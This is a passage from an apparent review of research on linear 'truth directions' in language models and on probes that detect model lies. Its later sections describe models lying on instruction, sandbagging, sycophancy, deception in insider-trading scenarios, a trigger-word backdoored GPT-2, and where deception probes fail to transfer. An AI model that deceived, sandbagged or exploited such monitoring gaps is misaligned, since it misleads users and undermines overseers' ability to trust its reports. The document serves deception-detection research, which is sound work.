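In Llama-2-13B, Schouten and colleagues also moved the activations for accepted premises towards the false side, without intervening on the rest of the text. Answers that the premises supported became less probable, by up to about ten percentage points, and answers that the premises contradicted became more probable. A single signal that the text is unreliable would have made both less probable, so the model seems to use the truth of each premise to judge the statements that depend on it. This is better evidence that the direction plays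 a causal role than the push in Llama-3-8B, because the effect reverses when the premises contradict the answer instead of supporting it. The result also shows a use for truth that is missing from the toy world, where no claim implies or contradicts another.

A model might also accept whatever it reads. Schouten and colleagues found that the later layers of the instruction-tuned OLMo-7B were more sensitive than those of the base version to whether a premise was affirmed or denied. But accepting what it reads can't explain the result in Llama-3-8B, because accepting a false claim about one person's language gives no reason to doubt a claim about another person's.

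### Learning order in Pythia-6.9B

Ravfogel and colleagues tested each saved copy of Pythia-6.9B on inputs of four CounterFact statements, the first three of which were either all true or all false. They measured how often the model's top prediction for the last statement was correct, how much more uncertain the model was after a false context than after a true one (the entropy gap), and how well a linear probe could tell the two contexts apart. The percentages in brackets, calculated from their figures, show how much of its final value each measure had reached, counting the probe's score from 0.5.

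| Training step | Correct answers | Entropy gap | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% (1%) | 0.005 (1%) | 0.467 (none) |
| 3,000 | 24.2% (28%) | 0.219 (42%) | 0.587 (26%) |
| 10,000 | 54.7% (63%) | 0.286 (55%) | 0.667 (50%) |
| 20,000 | 65.5% (75%) | 0.355 (69%) | 0.754 (77%) |
| 60,000 | 77.2% (88%) | 0.421 (81%) | 0.802 (91%) |
| 100,000 | 83.5% (95%) | 0.479 (92%) | 0.818 (96%) |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.831 |

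Ravfogel and colleagues see a pattern similar to the toy model's two phases, with a jump in memorisation followed by a slower rise in the entropy gap. They acknowledge that the gap and the probe's accuracy start to rise before memorisation levels off. The similarity looks weak in the bracketed figures, where all three measures rise almost together and the entropy gap is further along than memorisation at step 3,000. In the fully trained toy models, separation came long after memorisation.

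Their explanation is that Pythia's training keeps introducing new facts, whereas the toy analysis assumes that a single gradient step covers every fact. This fits the circuit, because once a model has learned to subtract "Paris" whenever "Paris" appears in its input, that subtraction can cancel a newly memorised fact about Paris straight away. Only the earliest facts should therefore show a delay. One could check this by recording when the model learns each fact and when a probe first detects false versions of it, since averages over all the facts can't show the order for individual facts.

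The measurements are also noisy. The probe scored 0.383 on the untrained model, which had not yet learned any facts. Its score later fell from 0.835 to 0.783 between steps 120,000 and 130,000, then recovered. A lag of a few thousand steps would be hard to see in these data.

### No sign that normalisation creates the separation

However, Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence in Pythia-6.9B for the prediction that layer normalisation itself makes truth linearly separable. Instead, the truth signal became readable gradually over many layers. They conclude that other mechanisms are probably involved, and describe the toy circuit as one possible route to a truth direction.

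This weakens the toy model's explanation of why the encoding is linear, which rests entirely on normalisation. Pythia's feedforward blocks could also make the encoding linear. Pythia might still compare the attribute in the text with the memorised one, but the experiment did not test for this separately.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, gives some evidence about where the signal comes from. It covers 14 small models from six families, most with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The main data are 250 pairs of CounterFact sentences that differ only in the last word before the full stop. Vicidomini records activations at the full stop, which is the same in both sentences, so any difference between the activations must have arrived through attention.

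In all 14 models, at the layer where truth was most readable, the attention block's output separated true from false better than the feedforward block's. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AUROCs were 0.845 for attention and 0.734 for feedforward. This fits the compare-then-copy strategy that most three-layer toy models learned, but it doesn't show which operation made the comparison, because attention in a deep model can pass on results from any earlier layer.

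Feedforward blocks also seem to make truth less readable in later layers. Vicidomini removed their outputs for three layers after the peak in nine models, and AUROC rose by between 0.053 and 0.211 according to the preprint's table, though its text gives the smallest gain as 0.019. In a related test on six models, removing just the part of the output that lay along the truth direction raised AUROC by only 0.014 on average. The toy model could not have predicted these results because it has only attention layers.

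### Negation and the second direction

The predictions so far assume that there is one truth direction to explain. Negation was the first serious challenge to that assumption. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, studied plain and negated statements on six topics, mainly at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B's instruction-tuned version. They approximated each activation as

h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P,

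where μ is the average activation for that topic and sentence type, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. Fitting this equation by least squares gives two directions. The general direction t_G points from false to true in both sentence types. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in plain statements and from true to false in negated ones.

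The general direction, t_G, separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. A probe trained only on plain statements finds a mixture of t_G and t_P, which explains why earlier probes had failed on statements containing "not". The first two principal components (the directions of greatest variation) accounted for more than 60% of the truth-related variation between topic averages and closely matched t_G and t_P. Adding German statements or sentences with "and" and "or" revealed no large third component. Bürger and colleagues found a similar two-dimensional pattern in Gemma, LLaMA-2 and Mistral models, but they claim only that truth has at least two dimensions. After they removed both directions, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, using features that did not transfer to other topics.

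The product τp has a simple meaning, although the paper doesn't describe it this way.

| Statement | τ (truth) | p (plain or negated) | τp | City and country match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 | yes |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | +1 | −1 | no |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 | yes |
| Paris is not in Spain | +1 | −1 | −1 | no |

So t_P is the direction an activation moves in when the subject and the attribute match, which is the toy model's signal. In a world without negation, a match always means a true claim, so a toy model trained there cannot distinguish t_P from t_G. To get from a match to truth, a real model must also account for "not", which is the XOR problem.

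If this reading is right, t_P should appear in earlier layers than t_G, and it does. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain city statements at every layer of the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on these statements. On the negated versions, they ranked the false statement above the true one in nearly every pair from layer 4 to layer 10, giving an AUROC close to 0. Their AUROC then became high in the middle layers.

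At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers t_G dominated. If the two directions are perpendicular, applying the interaction formula to these shares gives a rough abstraction score between plain and negated statements of about −0.6 at layer 7, 0 at layer 12, and above 0 in later layers.

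Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional pattern is a stage in the model's processing that happens to be balanced at layer 12. They also say that early probes mainly capture sentence polarity. But a match signal can separate "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Spain", while polarity alone can't because neither sentence is negated.

Vicidomini found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B, halfway through its 28 layers. A direction fitted to plain statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new plain statements but 0.079 on negated ones, and the cosine similarity between the plain and negated truth directions was −0.415. The general direction still reached 0.954 on negated statements. Truth was therefore linearly separable across both sentence types at this layer, even though it was far from linearly encoded.

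This evidence doesn't show that the match signal comes from the toy circuit, because a model could also produce it from how often "Paris" and "France" occur together. Either way, the evidence suggests that the toy model describes an early stage of the computation, and that a further step must combine the match with the wording of the sentence to produce the truth direction.

### Counting, arithmetic and instructions

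Poulis and colleagues also varied how much work a model must do to judge a statement. The easier statements are about one city, negate a fact or join two facts with "and". Harder ones are about how many of five listed cities are in a given country. A separate set contains equations with one, two or three operations, and their wrong answers differ from the right one by at most 10.

Truth became readable in early to middle layers for the easier factual tasks, but much later for arithmetic and counting. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on the easier factual tasks, even though the model retrieves factual answers and computes arithmetic ones. Transfer failed on harder tasks. A probe trained on two-step equations scored below 0.65 on three-step ones, and a probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five,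 although one trained directly on the longer lists reached 0.82.

Some of these limits might arise if the model detects false statements by comparing its own answer with the one in the text. It could then detect a wrong sum only if it had already worked out the right one, which is less likely with three operations. In the counting tasks, the number comes before the list ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany"), so the model can't compare the number with a memorised answer when it reads it. This explanation is speculative, because the experiments did not measure whether the models could solve the tasks, and the harder statements are also longer.

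Instructions also changed the direction. When the question "Is the following correct?" came before a simple factual statement, the truth direction was almost perpendicular to the one found without the question, though different wordings of the question gave similar directions. With the question, probes trained on two-step equations also transferred much better to simple facts, with an average AUROC of 0.96. The question adds no information about whether the statement is true, so a theory based only on clues to the source's reliability would not predict the change. The model may be preparing to judge the statement, in which case its training to predict words such as "true" and "correct" would be relevant.

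### How much fits on one axis

Vicidomini measured how much information a single direction misses by comparing it with a full linear probe on the same activations. To find the direction, Vicidomini subtracted the activation of the false sentence from that of the true one in each pair, then took the direction along which these differences are largest overall. The table shows AUROCs for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

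| Material | Single axis | Full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 CounterFact pairs | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs mixing CounterFact with TruthfulQA, a set of common misconceptions | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

A full probe also classifies statements along only one direction, but training can adjust that direction to suppress irrelevant variation, so the gap does not directly measure the number of dimensions. Still, its size on mixed material suggests that the largest differences between true and false sentences do not point in the same direction for every kind of fact. The two datasets also differ in format, which could explain part of the gap.

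Vicidomini also claims that the gap is smaller when a model has learned more of the facts, but the evidence for this is poor. The gaps for common facts and for CounterFact are nearly equal, and the claimed trend within each model family does not hold in the preprint's table. In the Granite family, the model that had learned 34% of the facts had a slightly larger gap than the one that had learned 26%. The two Gemma models had learned about the same share, 36% and 34%, but had gaps of 0.098 and 0.007.

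The choice of token also affects how many dimensions truth appears to have. Without a full stop, the last token was the answer itself, and the average gap across six models fell from 0.094 to 0.016. The sentences in each pair were then slightly distinguishable even before the first layer, when the model had computed nothing. A truth signal that appears one-dimensional can therefore come partly from the words themselves.

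The differences between kinds of fact appear to be systematic. Vicidomini fitted a separate axis for each category and found that the categories with similar axes were largely the same across models. A toy model with one relation can't show this pattern because it has no categories to compare. Ravfogel and colleagues propose training on several relations that share the same hidden truth bit, which would show whether the circuit produces one direction for all of them or a separate direction for each.

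## Would the same argument make deception linear?

A person who says that Paris is in Spain may be mistaken, acting in a play or lying. To deceive is to try to mislead someone by asserting something you do not believe, so deception depends on the speaker's belief and purpose rather than on whether the statement is false. Researchers usually treat a language model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt encourages a different one.

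### Lying depends on a product

Take the claim that Paris is in France. Let b be +1 if a speaker believes the claim and −1 if they believe it is false. Let a be +1 if they assert it and −1 if they deny it.

| Belief b | Assertion a | Product ab | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | honest and right |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | honest but mistaken |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | lying |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | lying, but accidentally right |

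Only the product separates lies from honest statements, which makes lying another XOR. Suppose a model's activations simply add a part for the belief and a part for the assertion:

h = μ + bu + av.

As in the earlier XOR example, the honest pair and the lying pair share a midpoint, here μ, so no linear probe can separate them. A probe needs an interaction component:

h = μ + bu + av + ab d.

If d has a component outside the plane of u and v, a probe along that component reads ab directly. This is an inference from the earlier theory, not a finding about deception.

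An interaction component makes lying linearly separable, but a linear encoding requires more. For a speaker who believes the claim, switching from honesty to lying shifts the activation by −2v − 2d. For a speaker who disbelieves it, the shift is 2v − 2d. If v and d are perpendicular, the abstraction score between the two cases is

α = (‖d‖² − ‖v‖²) / (‖d‖² + ‖v‖²).

This is the earlier formula with the interaction in place of the concept. If d is half as long as v, the score is −0.6, and a probe trained only on speakers who believe the claim would tend to rank the other speakers in reverse order.

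Deception also requires an intent to mislead, since actors say things they don't believe without meaning to mislead anyone. If disbelief and intent can each be read linearly as 0 or 1, a linear probe can easily detect the combination, because their sum exceeds 1.5 only when both are present.

The product is also easier to get when the model states a whole sentence, because we can take the claim to be the sentence itself. Then a is always +1, and the model is lying whenever it disbelieves the sentence. An ordinary truth direction would find these lies, because earlier layers have already compared the subject with the attribute. The difficulty remains for yes-or-no answers, multiple-choice letters and speakers whose beliefs differ from the model's.

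### Models may compute the product anyway

The XOR of two features can sometimes be read from a language model's activations even when the model has no obvious use for it. Marks (2024) reported this in a forum post, *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* He had expected his experiments to refute another researcher's claim. He took the plain and negated city statements from his work with Tegmark and put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest. He then trained linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B's activations at the final full stop.

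The probes could tell almost perfectly whether a statement began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. This combination, the XOR of the two features, seems unlikely to help the model predict text. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still read each feature separately, but their accuracy on the XOR was no better than 75%. A probe can get that score by answering yes whenever at least one feature is present, which is right in three of the four cases. So high-dimensional activations alone don't explain the result, and something the model learned in training must contribute.

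The replies to the post make the finding look less general. One commenter tried a similar test on another model, combining "Alice" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes scored above 90% on each feature but at most 75% on the XOR, although the commenter had low confidence in this result. Another reported that probes on Pythia-70m exceeded 75% only in the last layer at one stage of training. Marks also agreed that his small dataset, with 1,500 statements of each type, had made the training and test examples dependent on each other, which could explain why some of his probes scored below 50%.

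Another commenter suggested that a model computes each of two features slightly differently when the other is present, for example because both rely on the same attention heads. If the difference is systematic, it is an interaction component, produced as a side effect. If the same happens with belief and assertion, a probe could find lies even though the distinction doesn't help the model.

A side effect would probably be weak, however. In Marks's plots the XOR became visible only from about the sixth direction of greatest variation, while "not" lay along the first. This matters for transfer. Suppose a probe learns to read a feature from data in which a second feature never changes. It will also pick up their XOR, which looks identical in that data. If the XOR's component is r times as long as the feature's own, a probe along the difference in averages has a signal proportional to 1 + r²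 in training and 1 − r² once the second feature flips. At r = 1 the signal vanishes, as Marks argues. At r = ⅓ it falls by only a fifth. (The general formula is not in the post.)

### Why a direction for lying might form

The truth co-occurrence argument has a close parallel for lying. A witness who has lied under oath is likely to lie again, so a model that tracks a "dishonest speaker" variable can better predict the rest of the testimony. This extends the persona hypothesis of Joshi and colleagues from groups of truthful authors to individual speakers.

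We can estimate the incentive with a simple model of a novel in which the reader knows what each character believes. Suppose 10% of characters are dishonest and always assert the opposite of what they believe, while the rest are honest. A character's first claim reveals whether they are honest, and knowing this saves H₂(0.1), or 0.47 bits, on each later yes-or-no claim.

A circuit that detects mismatches could supply the interaction. If Ravfogel and colleagues' toy transformer compared the text with a speaker's belief instead of a memorised fact, the same cancellation would detect lies. For a model's own false sentences, it could be the same circuit. To detect a lie by a character in a novel, the model would have to retrieve the character's belief from earlier in the text, which the toy model can't do because it stores every fact in its weights.

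### Why it might not

Real liars lie only some of the time. If the dishonest characters lie in only one claim out of five, knowing who is dishonest saves 0.07 bits per claim instead of 0.47. A model could recover much of the difference by working out which claims a character has a reason to lie about, so training would reward it for tracking motives as well as dishonesty. Lies also tend to support each other, and training on coherent falsehoods can reward a model for learning the particular false story rather than a general notion of falsehood.

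Different kinds of lie also lead to different text. A flattering lie may lead to thanks, and a false alibi to another question from the detective. Under Yang and colleagues' abstraction law, there is less pressure to give a concept a shared direction if it changes the targets differently in each context. These calculations and arguments are inferences, and none of the experiments below measures the incentive in pretraining text.

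A third difficulty affects the experiments themselves. Researchers usually obtain lies by telling a model to lie. Let I be +1 if the prompt asks for honesty and −1 if it asks for lying. A model that complies gives the answer a = Ib, and therefore

ab = b(Ib) = I,

because b² = 1. The product that was supposed to be hard to read is now written in the prompt. A linear probe can separate the lies perfectly by reading the instruction, even if the activations contain no interaction between belief and assertion.

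### Lies on instruction

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) has this problem. Long, Fu and colleagues asked models to judge statements as "True" or "False". One prompt demanded correct answers, one was neutral, and one told the model to be deceptive and answer incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged 97.1% of plain statements correctly with the honest prompt and 10.3% with the deceptive one. It complied less with the deceptive prompt on negated statements, judging 32.4% correctly. Mistral-7B barely complied, judging 92.2% of plain statements correctly with the deceptive prompt.

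Linear probes could predict the answer under all three prompts just before the model gave it, most accurately at layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B. Long and colleagues infer that the factual signal remains when the model is told to lie and that later layers reverse the answer. But they trained separate probes for each prompt, and under the deceptive prompt the answer is usually the opposite of the belief, so a probe could predict the answer by detecting the belief and reversing it. Their result shows that the belief or the intended answer is linearly readable while the model lies, but it doesn't show that lying itself is linearly readable.

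They also decomposed the activations with sparse autoencoders, networks that express each activation as a combination of a few learned features. On statements about cities, the deceptive prompt sharply changed Llama's average features around layers 10 to 15, while the honest and neutral prompts produced similar features. Either a representation of lying or a representation of the word "dishonest" in the prompt would cause such a shift.

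A better test comes from cases where models are told to lie but don't. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested four Gemma 3 models (1 to 27 billion parameters) on 1,000 factual questions, with prompts that asked for honest or deliberately false answers. Linear probes on the last token of the answer reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 in every model. However, the model had answered correctly in 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive examples.

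The probes classified these failed lies as deceptive, although probes that measured lying should have classified them as honest. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.998 for the real lies and 0.999 for the correct answers given under the deceptive prompt. In the 27-billion-parameter model, it was 1.000 and 0.998. Kumar notes that the probes could be detecting either an "intent to deceive" or just the prompt. The wording of the answers doesn't explain the probes' accuracy, at least in the smallest model, where a classifier given only the text scored about 0.56. But information about the prompt could have reached the probes through attention.

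### Transfer between kinds of lie

Transfer is a stricter test, because a probe that has learned a feature of one prompt should fail on lies that arise in another way. Kumar also used role-played deception and examples from the MASK benchmark, in which a model's answer contradicts its estimated belief. The table shows AUROCs for the 27-billion-parameter model.

| Probe trained on | Instructed false answers | Role-play | MASK |
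|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed false answers | 1.000 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.000 | 0.222 |
| MASK | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.000 |

Probes detected each kind of deception almost perfectly but hardly transferred to the other kinds. Scores of 0.147 and 0.222 mean that the probes mostly ranked lies as more honest than honest answers. Transfer depended on the model. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the role-play probe scored 0.874 and 0.854 on the other two kinds. Each probe used the layer that worked best on its own training data, so Kumar also tried the layer that worked best on the target data, but this did not improve average transfer in the two larger models.

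Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found a similar pattern in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They trained probes on fabricated claims from a chat dataset and tested them on four kinds of lie. In one, the model tries to convince a user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In another, it hides that it knows the user's gender. In the other two, the model is in a harmful context and either picks an answer it had previously rejected or denies having hazardous knowledge. The table gives AUROCs for probes at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

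| Kind of lie | Linear probe, transferred | Quadratic probe, transferred | Linear probe trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about itself | 0.84 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Hidden knowledge of gender | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Denial of hazardous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

A quadratic probe can multiply two readings from the same activation. If the activations merely added a belief part and an assertion part, it could compute the product ab, which a linear probe could not. The quadratic probe had no consistent advantage here, although in Gemma-2-27B it raised the score on denials of hazardous knowledge from 0.35 to 0.54. The lack of a consistent advantage is only modest evidence against a hidden product, because the quadratic probe also had to transfer from fabricated claims and might have failed for the same reasons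 as the linear one.

The scores in the last column are not directly comparable with the others. Moustafa and colleagues trained the probes for that column on activations from a follow-up exchange, in which they asked the model "Was your last response deceptive?" and supplied the answer "No". The follow-up question may prompt the model to compute something it had not computed while lying.

Moustafa and colleagues interpret the 0.13 as a sign that the representation of a fabrication is reversed when a model falsely denies having dangerous knowledge. But the denial also resembles an ordinary refusal, and a probe might associate safety-conscious wording with honesty. They also list the large difference between the training and test data as a limitation.

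### Sycophancy and reversed expectations

Ying and colleagues built two further datasets for cases in which the truth differs from what is socially expected. To obtain sycophantic lies, they first asked a model science and mathematics questions with no added context. They then repeated each question with an invented user biography, such as one describing a PhD in mathematics, and the answer that user preferred. They counted a response as a lie if the model switched from its original answer to the user's, and paired each lie with a case in which the model kept its answer.

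For the other dataset, Ying and colleagues took true and false statements and preceded them with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. They labelled the true statements as lies because the user now expects falsehoods. They call this expectation-inverted lying.

Probes trained on the five types of truth transferred to some existing deception benchmarks. But on the two new datasets, their AUROC was only about 0.55 in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary true and false statements.

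Neither failure is clear evidence about lying as defined by belief and assertion. In the expectation-inverted data, a model that produces a true statement asserts something it believes, so the statement is honest according to the product ab but labeled a lie in the dataset. A probe that tracked literal truth would therefore score near 0 on these labels. The score of 0.55 means that the probe tracked neither literal truth nor expectation reliably, perhaps because the instruction to pretend had changed the truth representation. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the sensitivity to preceding instructions that Poulis and colleagues found.

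Sycophancy raises a different problem, because a model that changes its answer after a user introduces themselves as a mathematician and gives their view may be lying to please the user or may have changed its mind. The initial answer measures only what the model believed before it read the user's message. If the message changed its belief too, the belief b still matches the answer a, and a lie probe should not flag the new answer. To distinguish the two cases, one would need to measure the belief again after the model has read the message, for instance by asking it to advise a third person.

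Comparing base and chat models is more informative for the argument from next-token prediction, because base models have only had pretraining. Probes trained on four types of truth (without the ethical statements) reached 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Pretraining thus seems to leave some overlap between the models' representations of false statements and sycophantic answers, which further training reduces. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change in geometry may explain why chat models are more sycophantic. But the experiment shows only a correlation, and the increased sycophancy could equally have caused the change in geometry.

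### What a joint probe can show

A probe can fail to transfer even if one direction works for every kind of lie. Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all their datasets together, and it performed about as well on each dataset as the best separately trained probe. They conclude that a domain-general truth direction exists, but that probes trained on one domain fail to find it.

This shows that one flat boundary can separate every kind of lie in the study, but not that the model has a single representation of lying. Suppose four kinds of lie shift the activation along four perpendicular directions, e₁ to e₄. A probe along e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄ responds to all four, even though every pair has an abstraction score of 0. Ying and colleagues also suggest in their discussion that universal directions may be combinations of specific ones.

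They looked for both sorts of direction by training a probe, removing its direction from the activations and then training another. The first direction they found using all the data had accuracies from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on concealed insider trading, and several later ones also worked across domains. After removing the general directions and those shared by several domains, they still found directions that were accurate in one domain and close to chance in the others. So the activations contain linear information at several levels of generality.

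The way they measured similarity between probes helps to explain transfer. Ordinary cosine similarity accounted for 56% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets. A version weighted by the covariance of the test data,

w_A · Σw_B / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)),

accounted for 98%. Here w_A and w_B are the probe directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This quantity is simply the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the test data, although the paper doesn't describe it that way. If one probe is nearly perfect on that data, another whose outputs correlate with it will also do well, so the close fit is less surprising than it looks. It does show why a low ordinary cosine can be misleading. Two probes may differ mainly along directions in which the activations hardly vary.

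Ying and colleagues also tested whether Llama-8B uses these directions, by pushing its activations along them while it chose between right and wrong answers to 1,024 factual questions. Most domain-specific directions increased its preference for the right answer, by 0.05 on average in log-probability, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the questions tested factual knowledge rather than lying. Still, the results give no reason to think that the model relies on the general direction when it answers.

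*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) examines why a probe misses what different lies have in common. Yoo and Skapars trained probes on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on two insider-trading scenarios and on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly. They then restricted the probe to a few principal components of the role-play activations, which they chose using labelled examples from the target dataset.

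| Target | Ordinary role-play probe | Role-play probe on selected components | Components selected, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.929 | 15 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 | 14 |

The remaining insider-trading scenario already had a score of 0.874 without selection. The improved probes' weights came only from role-play examples, so role-played lies must share some linear structure with the other lies. An ordinary probe also gives weight to features that are useful only for role-play, which obscure this structure. Yoo and Skapars acknowledge that the selected-component scores are an upper bound, because they used target labels to choose the components. When a language model instead chose components without target labels, using descriptions of what they seemed to encode, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662. The study covers one model and one source dataset,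 and does not test whether the model uses the selected components.

Kumar found a similar result for writing style. Probes trained on ordinary answers fell to chance in the 27-billion-parameter model when it answered in styles such as pirate talk or Shakespearean English. Adding four styles to the training data raised the average AUROC to 0.983 on four other styles left out of training. Here too, the linear information was present, but probes trained on narrow data missed it. However, the model was instructed to lie in every case, so the broader probe may only be better at detecting an instruction to lie.

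### A shared signature of instructed lies

The strongest claim of a common representation comes from a preprint on small models. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) trained a probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B's lies about geography and tested it on science and history. The probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on every transfer. But all the lies followed the same invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions, so the probe may have learned to recognise this template, as Nyoma acknowledges.

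A harder test changed both the template and the model. Some lies came from a bluffing game in which the model had to convince the user of something false. To compare models with activations of different sizes, Nyoma described each activation by its cosine similarities to the activations for 48 neutral prompts. Across Qwen, Phi-3 and SmolLM2, the average AUROC was 0.821 when both the model family and the type of prompt differed.

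This is better evidence of something shared, but what is shared could still be the idea of saying something false on purpose, which both prompts express. Prompt length is another problem. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to match the length of the lying ones, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 still worked, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. Nyoma leaves the Phi-3 result unresolved because the padding affected that model's activations unusually strongly.

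Adding the lie direction to Qwen's activations also produced no coherent lie in eight attempts, and subtracting it never restored the truth. So a direction can identify the prompts that produce lies without controlling whether the model lies.

Unlike most probe studies, one of Nyoma's experiments was designed to separate lying from being wrong. Nyoma fine-tuned one GPT-2 model to answer correctly except after a trigger word, and another to give only wrong answers. The first model presumably still stored the right answer when it responded falsely. Its activations were less concentrated in a few directions, with 0.165 of their total strength outside the top eight, against 0.077 for the model that was simply wrong. However, only the first model's prompt contained a trigger word, which might have spread the activations out. The measure is also not a linear probe, so it can't show that the conflict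 between the stored answer and the given one has a consistent direction.

### Directions for dishonest characters

If models track dishonest speakers, directions derived from characters they play should help detect lies elsewhere. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tested this in Llama-3.2-3B. They told the model to play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and an archivist. They asked every character the same ten questions about what to disclose at work, then averaged the model's activations for each character.

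The direction of greatest variation between these averages cleanly separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones. The model's default assistant character lay close to the honest group. Scores along this direction also carried some information about lies in five other datasets, though these were not used for training. When Mahadik and Skapars trained probes on only the three main character directions, most transfers between datasets improved, but some results within a single dataset got worse. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters gave broadly similar results.

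This supports the idea that representations of dishonest characters share a linear feature, which overlaps with features of lies in other settings. It doesn't establish that tracking lies helps a model predict pretraining text, because the researchers chose the characters and told the model how to behave. The questions were also about withholding information, so the direction may represent secrecy or concern for appearances rather than a mismatch between belief and assertion.

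The five sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters, with good transfer within each and poor transfer between them. Character directions improved transfer between the clusters, but the split suggests that even one named kind of dishonesty can have several representations.

### One direction, several, or none

The studies bear on three possible encodings, which predict different results.

| Encoding | Predicted result | Evidence |
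|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | A probe trained on one kind of lie works on the others | Kumar and Moustafa and colleagues found many scores near or below chance |
| Several linear directions | Linear probes work within each kind, transfer is uneven, and one probe can cover many kinds after joint training | Ying and colleagues, Kumar, and Yoo and Skapars found this pattern |
| Nonlinear encoding | Linear probes fail even within one kind, while more flexible probes succeed | Kumar's small neural-network probes scored about the same as linear ones |

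The evidence favours several linear directions that partly overlap. The evidence against a single shared direction is that probes fail to transfer. Kumar also argues against a single direction from the number of components a probe needs, but this argument is weaker. Probes restricted to the first principal component of the activations scored only 0.61 to 0.80, while those using five components scored 0.91 to 0.99. But the first component is the direction of greatest variation, not the one that best separates lies from honest answers. An ordinary linear probe also reads a single direction, and it scored at least 0.998 on the same data.

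The evidence against a nonlinear encoding is weaker than it appears in the table. Kumar's probes had little room for improvement, and they appear to detect the instruction to lie. A linear encoding of that instruction would be unsurprising. Ying and colleagues looked only for linear structure. A model might represent instructions to lie linearly but represent the mismatch between its belief and its answer in some other way, or not at all.

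An experiment could separate these by keeping the deceptive prompt fixed and comparing the model's lies with its truthful answers. The questions would need yes-or-no answers, with "yes" and "no" equally common in both the model's beliefs and its answers, among the lies and among the truthful answers. No single factor, whether the instruction, the belief or the answer, could then identify a lie. If a linear probe could still identify lies on new questions, the activations would have to contain the interaction component that the belief-and-assertion analysis requires.

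## Would the same argument make harmfulness linear?

Chat models are language models that developers have trained further to follow instructions, and usually to refuse dangerous requests. They must therefore represent something about harm, but "harmfulness" can mean three things: that a text concerns a harmful subject, that the model judges a request to be harmful, or that the model refuses. These usually occur together, so researchers can easily confuse them in experiments. The table lists requests where they don't all occur together.

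| Request | Harmful subject? | Harmful request? | Does the model decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the benefits of yoga | no | no | no |
| Write a blackmail message | yes | yes | usually |
| When did armies first use poison gas? | yes | no | usually not |
| How do I sever my employment with a company? | no | no | Llama 3 did |
| Describe this photo (with no photo attached) | no | no | usually |

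The employment example comes from Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*.

### What training rewards

The predictions in this part are inferences from the earlier theory, not results from the papers.

Pretraining rewards a model for tracking the subject of a text, because an article about explosives uses different words from one about gardening. It gives much less reason to track whether the subject is harmful in general. Suppose the topic T determines whether a text is harmful, H. For a model that already represents T, knowing H adds no information about the next token Y:

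I(Y; H | T) = 0.

A general harmfulness feature could still be useful if the model had no room for a separate feature for every topic, or if harmful topics shared words such as "victim" and "illegal". But a linear probe could detect harmfulness without one, by adding up the directions for topics such as weapons, fraud and drugs, as it could with different kinds of lie.

Judging whether a request is harmful also requires some idea of what the user wants to do. If a request is harmful when it concerns a dangerous subject and the user wants to use it against someone, a linear probe can detect that combination, just as it can detect disbelief combined with an intent to mislead. The judgement therefore need not involve an XOR, as lying does. Safety training rewards it only indirectly, because the loss depends on the reply. A model with a separate test for each kind of harm could reach the same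 loss as a model with one general test.

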